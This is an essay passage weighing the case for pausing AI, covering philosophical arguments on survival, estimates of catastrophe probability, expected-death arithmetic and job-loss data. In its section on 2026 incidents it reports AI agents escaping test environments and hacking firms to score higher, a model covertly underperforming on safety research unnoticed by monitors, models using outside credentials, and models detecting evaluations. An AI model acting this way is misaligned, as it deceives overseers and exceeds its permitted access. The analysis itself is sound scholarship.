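Jonas admitted that logic alone could not establish the duty, because one can think without contradiction that humanity will end, or that people now alive will gain happiness in ways that prevent later generations from existing. He looked for a foundation in biology instead. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), Jonas reasoned that every organism works to keep itself alive and so treats its own existence as valuable, which he took as grounds for preferring existence to non-existence in general. He also held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, because even trying to escape all purposes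 is a purpose.

Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, objects that this capacity makes evil purposes possible as well as good ones, so it gives us no basis for choosing between them. The argument may also prove too much, since it would give every plant and insect a claim to human protection. Tiarsmith instead defends the duty by arguing that nobody can consistently hold that a moral principle binds everyone and also be indifferent to whether anyone remains to follow it.

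Many duties are conditional, however. A doctor ought to treat the sick, but has no duty to ensure that there are always sick people. Tiarsmith answers that if we owe things to future people only when they exist, a generation could ruin the planet and still meet its obligations by ensuring that nobody was born afterwards. This is a good reason to accept some duty to keep humanity going, but it does not show that the duty overrides all others. The dispute also matters less for AI than for the slow environmental damage that Jonas had in mind, because an AI catastrophe would kill people who already exist, and we can object to that without a theory of future generations.

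Another German philosopher, Karl-Otto Apel, held that anyone who takes part in an argument implicitly acknowledges the claims of everyone else who could take part, provided that they can justify those claims with reasons (*Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*). In a 1973 essay he derived from this a duty to keep the real community of arguers, the human species, alive and a duty to bring it closer to an ideal community in which everyone can take part on equal terms. He never treated survival as sufficient, because its point was to make this ideal possible. Schelkshorn, in *Dialogical reason and the foundations of intercultural ethics*, revises the theory but keeps a similar balance between preserving human life and a view of human well-being.

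Apel's theory has a gap like the one Jonas conceded. The members of a club can debate whether to dissolve it, and vote to do so, without contradicting themselves. Taking part in an argument may commit people to hearing everyone the decision affects, but it doesn't obviously commit them to keeping the argument going forever. In an essay reprinted in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), Apel also claimed that his ethics needed no forecast of history. That makes its foundation sturdier, but it also means the theory can't be used to judge how dangerous AI is.

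The American philosopher Alan Gewirth based his version, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), on the individual. Anyone who acts for a purpose thinks the purpose worth pursuing. To pursue any purpose, she needs freedom and a basic level of well-being, which starts with being alive. Gewirth argues that she must therefore regard these as goods she cannot do without and claim a right to them. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent, so she must grant the same right to every other agent. Many critics reject the step from needing something to having a right to it, because a person can need something for everything she does without believing that other people owe it to her.

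In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that our confidence in what we do depends, in some ways, more on strangers living after us than on our own survival. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In another case, nobody dies early but everyone is infertile, so the present generation is the last. Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. A scientist might see little point in a search for a cancer treatment that would take a century, and much else might seem pointless too.

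The philosopher Susan Wolf, replying in the same book, doubted that so much would lose its value, since people facing the end could still care for and comfort one another. Even if Scheffler is right, he has given people alive today a reason to want humanity to continue, but he has not shown that they should accept any sacrifice, however large, to make that more likely. His examples also count against putting each person's survival first, because people who know they will die still value many things.

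### From necessary to overriding

Suppose the future has value V if humanity survives and no value if it does not, and that humanity survives with probability s. The expected value of the future is then s × V. Survival is a strict precondition in this model, because if s is zero, the expected value is zero however large V is.

It can still be worth trading some safety for a higher V. With a 99% chance of survival and a V of 100, the expected value is 99. If a policy lowers the chance to 98% but raises V to 110, the expected value rises to 107.8. Any increase in V of more than about 1% would make up for the lost percentage point. Quality of life is as necessary as survival in this calculation, because the expected value is also zero if V is zero.

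A supporter of a pause might reply that AI could never raise V by that much, or that the gains will still be available later. Either reply could be right, but both are claims about the benefits of AI, and neither follows from survival being a precondition.

Someone could also refuse to multiply probabilities by stakes and give survival absolute priority. She would then have to prefer the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction to any amount of anything else. A society that followed this rule would spend everything beyond bare subsistence on bunkers and asteroid defenses, giving up the other goods that survival makes possible.

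People do not put their own survival before every other moral question, and others often admire them for it. Firefighters go into burning buildings to save strangers. Tiarsmith mentions Gandhi's hunger strikes to stop violence between Hindus and Muslims, and Socrates's teaching that the good life matters more than life itself.

Even Gewirth, who put life among the most basic goods, set limits on what people may do to preserve it. In a 1981 essay on absolute rights, he imagined terrorists who will destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse. He therefore did not think that preserving life, though a precondition of agency, outweighs every other moral consideration.

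### Russell, Hook and the survival of the species

Risking human extinction differs from a firefighter risking her own life, because it endangers everyone and could leave no one to carry on. This difference was at the center of a 1958 dispute in *The New Leader* between Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook over what the West should do if it had to choose between nuclear war and Communist rule.

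Russell preferred Communist rule to a nuclear war that could end humanity. Hook answered that survival is not the highest good, and that people who will do anything to survive will end up betraying everything else they care about. He also thought that a West prepared to fight could probably keep both peace and freedom. Russell replied that martyrs give up their own lives, whereas a nuclear war would also kill neutrals and children who had not made that choice. He added that humanity could not recover from extinction as it could from tyranny.

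Hook was right that survival is not worth every sacrifice, so it does not override every other moral concern. But Russell had a strong answer for the case they were discussing. His answer depended on tyrannies eventually ending, as they have tended to do when rulers lost the support of soldiers and officials. A dictator with AI soldiers and AI officials might not need anyone's support. If his rule could last forever, people would lose the chance of recovery that made Russell willing to accept tyranny.

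Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's rule that no one may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". The rule also covers survival under permanent control, since a humanity unable to decide anything for itself would have lost its essence in Jonas's sense. The same rule should worry supporters of a pause if enforcing a pause would take a world government with unchecked powers. Jonas asked whether people may be inhumane so that humans can go on living on Earth, a question Tiarsmith takes up at the end of the dissertation.

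The survival of the species is also a much weaker requirement than the survival of the people in it. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the war that killed 99% would leave 80 million survivors, who could still discuss ethics. If morality requires only that somebody survive, that condition would still be met after this war.

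A war that killed 99% of humanity would still be a terrible crime because of what it did to each person it killed. Most people who fear AI are thinking of deaths like these, so the precondition argument adds little to their case. Taken strictly, it could even justify sacrificing most of humanity to guarantee that a few survive. Torres warns that thinking about extinction often sets the interests of the species against those of identifiable people. One can separately argue that extinction would be far worse than the 99% war because it would also prevent all future lives, but that argument depends on how one counts people who do not yet exist.

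### Whether AI could carry on the discussion

The argument requires that somebody exist to discuss and value things, but not that they be human. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize (not the Peter Barnett who proposed a Halt), has used a similar point against the usual case for delay. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave no civilization, but AI systems that replaced us might build one. If they were conscious and their lives went well, a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally would have no obvious reason to prefer a human future. Barnett compares this to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. He suspects that people who want to delay AI are often attached to the human species as such.

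Barnett calls human extinction a terrible outcome for the people alive when it happens. But he says that anyone who objects on their behalf must also count what those people would lose by waiting.

His point damages the versions of the precondition argument that start from abilities. AI systems that could give reasons and respond to them might belong to Apel's community of arguers, and systems that acted for their own purposes might count as agents in Gewirth's sense. Torres notes that some futurists define "humanity" to include any successors with a comparable moral status. Two people could therefore both say they oppose human extinction even though one of them hopes machines will replace our species.

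Jonas can say more in reply, because he ties purposes to living things that must work to keep themselves alive. Tiarsmith explains that Jonas thought a clock serves only its maker's purpose and has none of its own. On this view, if a machine killed us, no one who mattered would be left. But Jonas made an exception for courts of law, which people also create, because judges pursue the court's purpose themselves. An AI system that plans and pursues goals does not fit easily with either example, so his distinction leaves open whether it has purposes of its own.

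Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the successor view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are replying to Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans, and to AI researcher Richard Sutton, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind and that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but they regard killing everyone as a monstrous wrong in itself, whatever comes afterwards.

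They also doubt that anything good would come afterwards. A superintelligence might not be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, because most possible goals have nothing to do with that. It could also use its head start to prevent any other civilization from arising nearby. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with intricate puppet shows that nobody watches.

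Their prediction about what a superintelligence would want is disputed. Barnett responds to this kind of worry by saying that an AI civilization might turn out better or worse than ours, so people should suspend judgment. But suspending judgment about the machines would not make the human deaths in his scenario any less certain. New beings with moral claims would also not cancel the claims of those already here, just as parents do not lose their right to life when their children grow up. Barnett's objection therefore shows that the precondition argument cannot protect humans specifically, but it does not weaken the ordinary moral rule against killing people, which can.

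### The people who die while others wait

A woman who dies of cancer during a pause can no longer take part in moral discussion either. If advanced AI would have cured her, the pause has deprived her of survival, which is supposed to come before every other moral question. When "survival" means the survival of each person, lives are at stake whether or not development is paused. Someone has to compare those lives, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to do numerically, and the principle that survival comes first does not determine the result.

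Supporters of a pause can avoid this by returning to the survival of the species, which one patient's death does not threaten. Jonas would probably have agreed with them. He doubted that greatly extending human life would be good, because a world without death would also have to end births and would lose the fresh perspective of the young. But curing cancer in a forty-year-old is far from abolishing death, and the woman could fairly ask why it is so important for humanity to continue if people's lives matter so little. A long pause also would not protect the species from other dangers, such as an engineered plague.

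The two kinds of loss still differ in whether anyone can respond to the mistake. If a pause turns out to be wrong, people can discover this, end it and work harder on the cures it delayed, though they cannot bring back the patients who died in the meantime. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the error. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux quote Jonas as writing that what matters most in an age of such dangers is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities". His advice doesn't require survival to be the highest good. People who disagree about what is worth living for, as Russell and Hook did, still have reason to want a future in which somebody can change course.

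People have a strong reason to avoid outcomes that nobody could later correct. These include extinction, but also a dictatorship or a loss of control to AI that people could survive but never reverse. How much this reason should count against a given AI system depends on how likely the system is to cause such an outcome.

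## How likely advanced AI is to kill people, and how the deaths are counted

Researchers' estimates of the *catastrophe probability*, the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or nearly everyone, range from zero to 99.99%. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how the deaths would happen.

### How AI could kill on a vast scale

In one scenario, an AI system escapes human control and pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. In another, it follows its users' instructions and helps them build a weapon.

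People who fear a loss of control rarely list the steps of their argument. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reconstruct them roughly as follows:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. They might then be unable to control it.
3. Intelligence does not commit a system to any particular goals, so its goals could conflict with human values.
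4. Whatever its final goal, the system would probably adopt certain intermediate goals that threaten people.

The last step, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, is the least obvious. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. So it has reasons to acquire computers and to stop anyone from interfering, even though it has no goal of harming people.

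All this shows only that people could build an AI that threatens humanity's existence. Estimating the probability requires estimating how likely each step is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, thinks the steps are very likely. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that superintelligence would almost certainly pursue goals, and probably the wrong ones. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. But greater speed doesn't guarantee better judgment, and Vold and Harris cite Yoshua Bengio's speculation that every kind of intelligence eventually runs into a wall of complexity, and David Chalmers's point that improvements may bring diminishing returns.

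A dangerous system might not need to be superhuman at everything. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks four types of skill would be enough to kill us all. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, which would let the system move between computers; persuasion, which would get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says companies already train for abilities very close to these. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, adds that such agents could earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If nobody could shut it down, a system with money and human helpers could then use weapons that people already know how to make, such as engineered viruses.

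Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with bad goals, so it could happen sooner than a disaster that depends on them. Someone who wants to kill thousands of strangers usually lacks the training to make a pathogen, and a capable model could make up for that by choosing the organism, explaining the laboratory work and fixing mistakes. The attacker would still have to get the materials, grow the pathogen and release it. Misuse is also less likely to kill everyone. Vold and Harris point out that to cause extinction directly, a threat has to reach every person on Earth, and an epidemic may miss remote places or a vaccine may stop it.

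### The spread of estimates

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers include futures in which people lose control but live. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a later round in 2024, but in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers, which predate the systems that now cause most concern.

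Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey, and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when the centre asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, existential threats did not dominate their answers. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a person can worry most about misinformation and still think extinction has a 5% chance.

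In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The chances by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, respectively. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before so many people died. The threshold is far short of extinction, so these figures are not catastrophe probabilities in the strict sense.

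Several people who work on AI safety give higher figures. Irving thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all, and that our actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon and warns that most people could die (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

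Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. Their near-certainty is conditional on superintelligence being built. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely if it is built, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone builds it, should put the overall risk from it at 45%.

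Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who now runs AMI Labs, says catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12%.

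Kauk also asked 241 AI models the researchers' question and got a median answer of 10%. The answers varied far less than those from humans. This adds almost nothing to the evidence, because the models learned from human writing that includes the earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys or experts.

### Why no observed frequency can settle the number

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the chance of superintelligence killing people this way, because nobody has built it. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, quote Yudkowsky in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) as admitting that forecasters lack the actuarial statistics for superintelligence that they have for asteroid strikes. Vold and Harris conclude that estimates of when or how such an event might happen are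 subjective and cannot be verified by observation.

Waiting to see what happens would give only limited evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is, and if it killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from the result. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade and a pessimist gives 50%. Survival is then 99% likely on the sceptic's view and 50% likely on the pessimist's, so an undecided observer who is alive in ten years should only about double the odds she gives to the sceptic being right.

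The estimates are also very sensitive to modest differences of judgment. For example, catastrophe might require four steps in turn: somebody builds superintelligence, it has the wrong goals, it escapes control, and it kills nearly everyone. Someone who gives each step a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 20% overall, while someone who gives each just under 19% gets about 0.12%. These overall figures are the estimates of the two groups in the 2023 study, and they differ by a factor of more than 160.

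Individuals also change their estimates. According to MIRI, Geoffrey Hinton once suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, then said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. More recently he has said 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

Irving does not claim that his 50% is precise. He says it reflects several basic debates about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late. That is a good reason not to wait for agreement, but unresolved debates alone do not make the odds even. Someone who treated three outcomes as equally likely (everyone dies, people live without control, all goes well) would put the chance that everyone dies at 33%. The estimate has to rest on his claims about what the systems will be able to do and what they will be trying to do,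 and there is now some direct evidence about those claims.

### What the incidents and tests of 2026 show

The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 also hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found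 no attempt to hide what they did.

These cases are evidence for part of the loss-of-control argument. The OpenAI agents used other people's computers to score well, much as the theorem prover would use more computers to prove theorems. They also used two of Irving's four skills, hacking and coordination. But there is no sign that any of these systems wanted power for its own sake or tried to harm people, and the companies regained control. The Claude models also had a false description of their situation, which makes their behavior less alarming than a deliberate escape would have been.

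In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The company's monitors mostly missed the behavior. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and said an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The model may have had decent motives, but the behavior is still worrying because developers hope to use AI to make later AI safe, and covertly poor work could give them false confidence.

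Other results are encouraging. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. When the company weakened the model's confinement in tests, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security (2026). The earlier Mythos 5 had done so in 39%. Developers can evidently reduce such behavior a great deal within one generation of models.

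The improvement is harder to interpret because the new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In a UK government test, an early version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests, and the score alone cannot distinguish between the two.

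Almost nobody thinks today's systems could kill everyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarizes it, found that they cannot cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger agrees that "the risk from present models is low", according to Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. He fears that AI will build much smarter versions of itself.

Tests on present models cannot rule that out, because testers cannot learn from a model that is unable to take over what it would do if it could. The 2026 evidence should therefore change people's views by different amounts. Anyone who thought AI systems would never act outside their limits was wrong. But a sceptic who expects safety methods to improve faster than the dangers can point to the fall from 39% to 3.1%. A pessimist can reply that nobody yet knows whether those methods work on a system smarter than its testers.

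### Counting the deaths

Even a very small chance of killing everyone produces a large expected number of deaths. A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people gives

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average, not a prediction of how many people will die. It reflects a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies and assumes that otherwise no one does. Averaging the deaths this way lets us compare such a risk with more familiar dangers.

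The total changes enormously if possible future people count as well. Parfit thought extinction far worse than his war that kills 99% of people, because Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom turned this into a number. If a billion people at a time live for 100 years each over a billion years, the total is

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10^16 lives.

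He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. The table lists each probability as the chance that everyone dies, although the sceptical forecasters and surveyed researchers also counted other outcomes.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected future lives lost, out of 10^16 |
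|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.12% (sceptics in the 2023 study) | 9.6 million | 12 trillion |
| 5% (median surveyed researcher) | 400 million | 500 trillion |
| 10% (Nanda's minimum) | 800 million | 1,000 trillion |
| 50% (Irving) | 4 billion | 5,000 trillion |

The people in the last column would never be born, so none of them would die. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence matters. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of people who might never exist count too. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, calls it "profoundly parochial" to risk so long a future for an advantage limited to the present. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome matters only insofar as it is good or bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. Jecker and colleagues take this side when they argue that AI would not wrong people whom it prevented from ever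 existing. That is plausible, but a defender of the impersonal view can accept it, since a world may be worse even if nobody in it has been wronged.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a problem for the last column that arises even on the impersonal view. Bostrom's figure describes how many people could live, but other disasters might end humanity long before a billion years have passed. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad examines a simple model in which each century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

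v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If r, the risk of extinction in each century, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all the risk from this century alone raises that to five. If r is 1%, removing this century's risk raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain in both cases is one century, or about a billion lives at the population Bostrom assumes, rather than 10^16.

The gain from removing this century's risk is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century. Removing this century's risk then adds 200,000 centuries to humanity's expected survival. Some people expect risk to fall this way, perhaps because a safe superintelligence would protect us from everything else. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a steep and lasting fall. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion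 years, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century.

There is a case for taking AI risk seriously whichever side of this argument is right. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone implies 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations. Even the expert panel's estimate for rapid progress, a 10% chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people, implies at least 80 million expected deaths.

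### Whether tiny probabilities would take over every decision

Critics suspect that this kind of arithmetic also supports absurd conclusions. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Bostrom described a secular version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous number of extra happy days. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

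The same trick works with Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. If an action reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 10^15, it saves ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected value should prefer it to saving nine people from a burning house. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so a person with a vivid enough story about extinction could justify almost any action or its opposite.

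Ignoring tiny probabilities, an obvious answer, creates its own problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die that day.

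Suppose someone holding a lottery ticket is repeatedly offered a trade for one with a slightly lower chance of a far larger prize. She can make every trade, which looks reckless. She can stop somewhere, but then she must refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight drop in probability. Or she can approve of every trade and yet prefer the first ticket to the last, which makes her preferences inconsistent. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has to accept one of these results. Their paradox doesn't settle what to do about AI, but it does show that dismissing small probabilities creates problems of its own. Stefánsson found the same for regulators who ignore risks below a threshold.

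People who worry about AI can reply more simply that their estimates are not tiny. Nobody dismisses a 10% risk of dying in surgery as Pascalian. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is about one in 800, and most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds of crashing. The Pascalian objection would apply to someone who put the risk at one in a trillion and still wanted a pause for the sake of 10^16 future people, but not to Irving, Hubinger or Nanda. Any of them could still be wrong about the number.

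The reply shows less about pausing than about the danger. If the risk is 10% and a pause removes only a thousandth of it, the chance that the pause saves everyone is one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that is still 800,000 expected lives saved, and regulators act on risks of that size. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency generally requires a cleanup when a contaminated site gives people more than a one-in-10,000 lifetime chance of cancer. But a one-week delay at one small company might change the risk so little that nobody could say whether it raised or lowered it, and multiplying a guess about the change by eight billion would not make the guess more reliable.

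## Lost jobs and lost human control as reasons for a pause

Advocates of a pause also warn of *displacement*, a word that covers two different harms. People may lose their work to AI, or they may lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture. A translator whose clients switch to AI loses work but can still vote and sue, while a pensioner has no job to lose but might lose influence under a government that no longer needs its citizens. Economists can already look for lost jobs in payroll records, but the loss of influence is still mostly a forecast.

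### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American figures come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

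This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so these records show no mass unemployment from AI. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

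French records show something similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, examined permanent contracts from 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen since November 2022 by 28% in the most exposed occupations, or about 75,000 a year, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that the gap is smaller among older workers.

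But young people in exposed jobs are also leaving them less often, with contract terminations down 23%. An occupation that used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, so it would lose only five workers a year despite hiring 28 fewer people. This may be why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

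*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. The analysis found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or roughly 4.5% fewer, than it would have if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. These groups, too, attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place".

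Statistics Canada's study of youth hiring in autumn 2026, however, found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (2026). *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), an earlier study for the agency, found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

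### Why the studies disagree about the cause

The studies make different comparisons. When an old trend is extended and compared with actual figures, the gap includes the effects of everything unusual since 2019, such as higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, both of which the Burning Glass researchers name as possible causes. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs removes the effects of anything that affected the whole economy equally, but not the effects of a shock to office work in particular.

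Education is the hardest of these shocks to separate from AI, because exposed jobs tend to need degrees. Without adjustments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halves to 9 points. The lower figure is the better estimate if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate.

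The timing gives some support to each side. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 or so are harder to explain as a reversal, because the decline continued for more than three years after that gain was gone.

ADP's customers may also be unrepresentative, since its sample has too many large firms and too many workers in occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in a national survey, which was within the margin of error. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

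The Canadian result is compatible with some effect from AI, because a weak economy can reduce all youth hiring while AI reduces it further in certain jobs. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes such a combination in Sweden, where the weaker economy explains most of the fall in job adverts but young people are also losing ground to older workers in AI-related fields. Mehdi and Frenette also list population shifts and the trade dispute with the United States as possible causes in Canada. AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job, but nobody yet knows how many.

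The total effect is even less certain, because AI can also create work by making firms more productive. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the net effect remains uncertain, and warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

Future losses could be much larger. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. According to the report, the economy could still create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one worker in seven could change jobs with little or no retraining.

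### From a lost job to an early death

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. They studied men who lost long-held jobs when their firms shrank sharply. In the year after the layoff, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect then fell steeply, but after twenty years their annual death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 could expect to live 1 to 1.5 fewer years.

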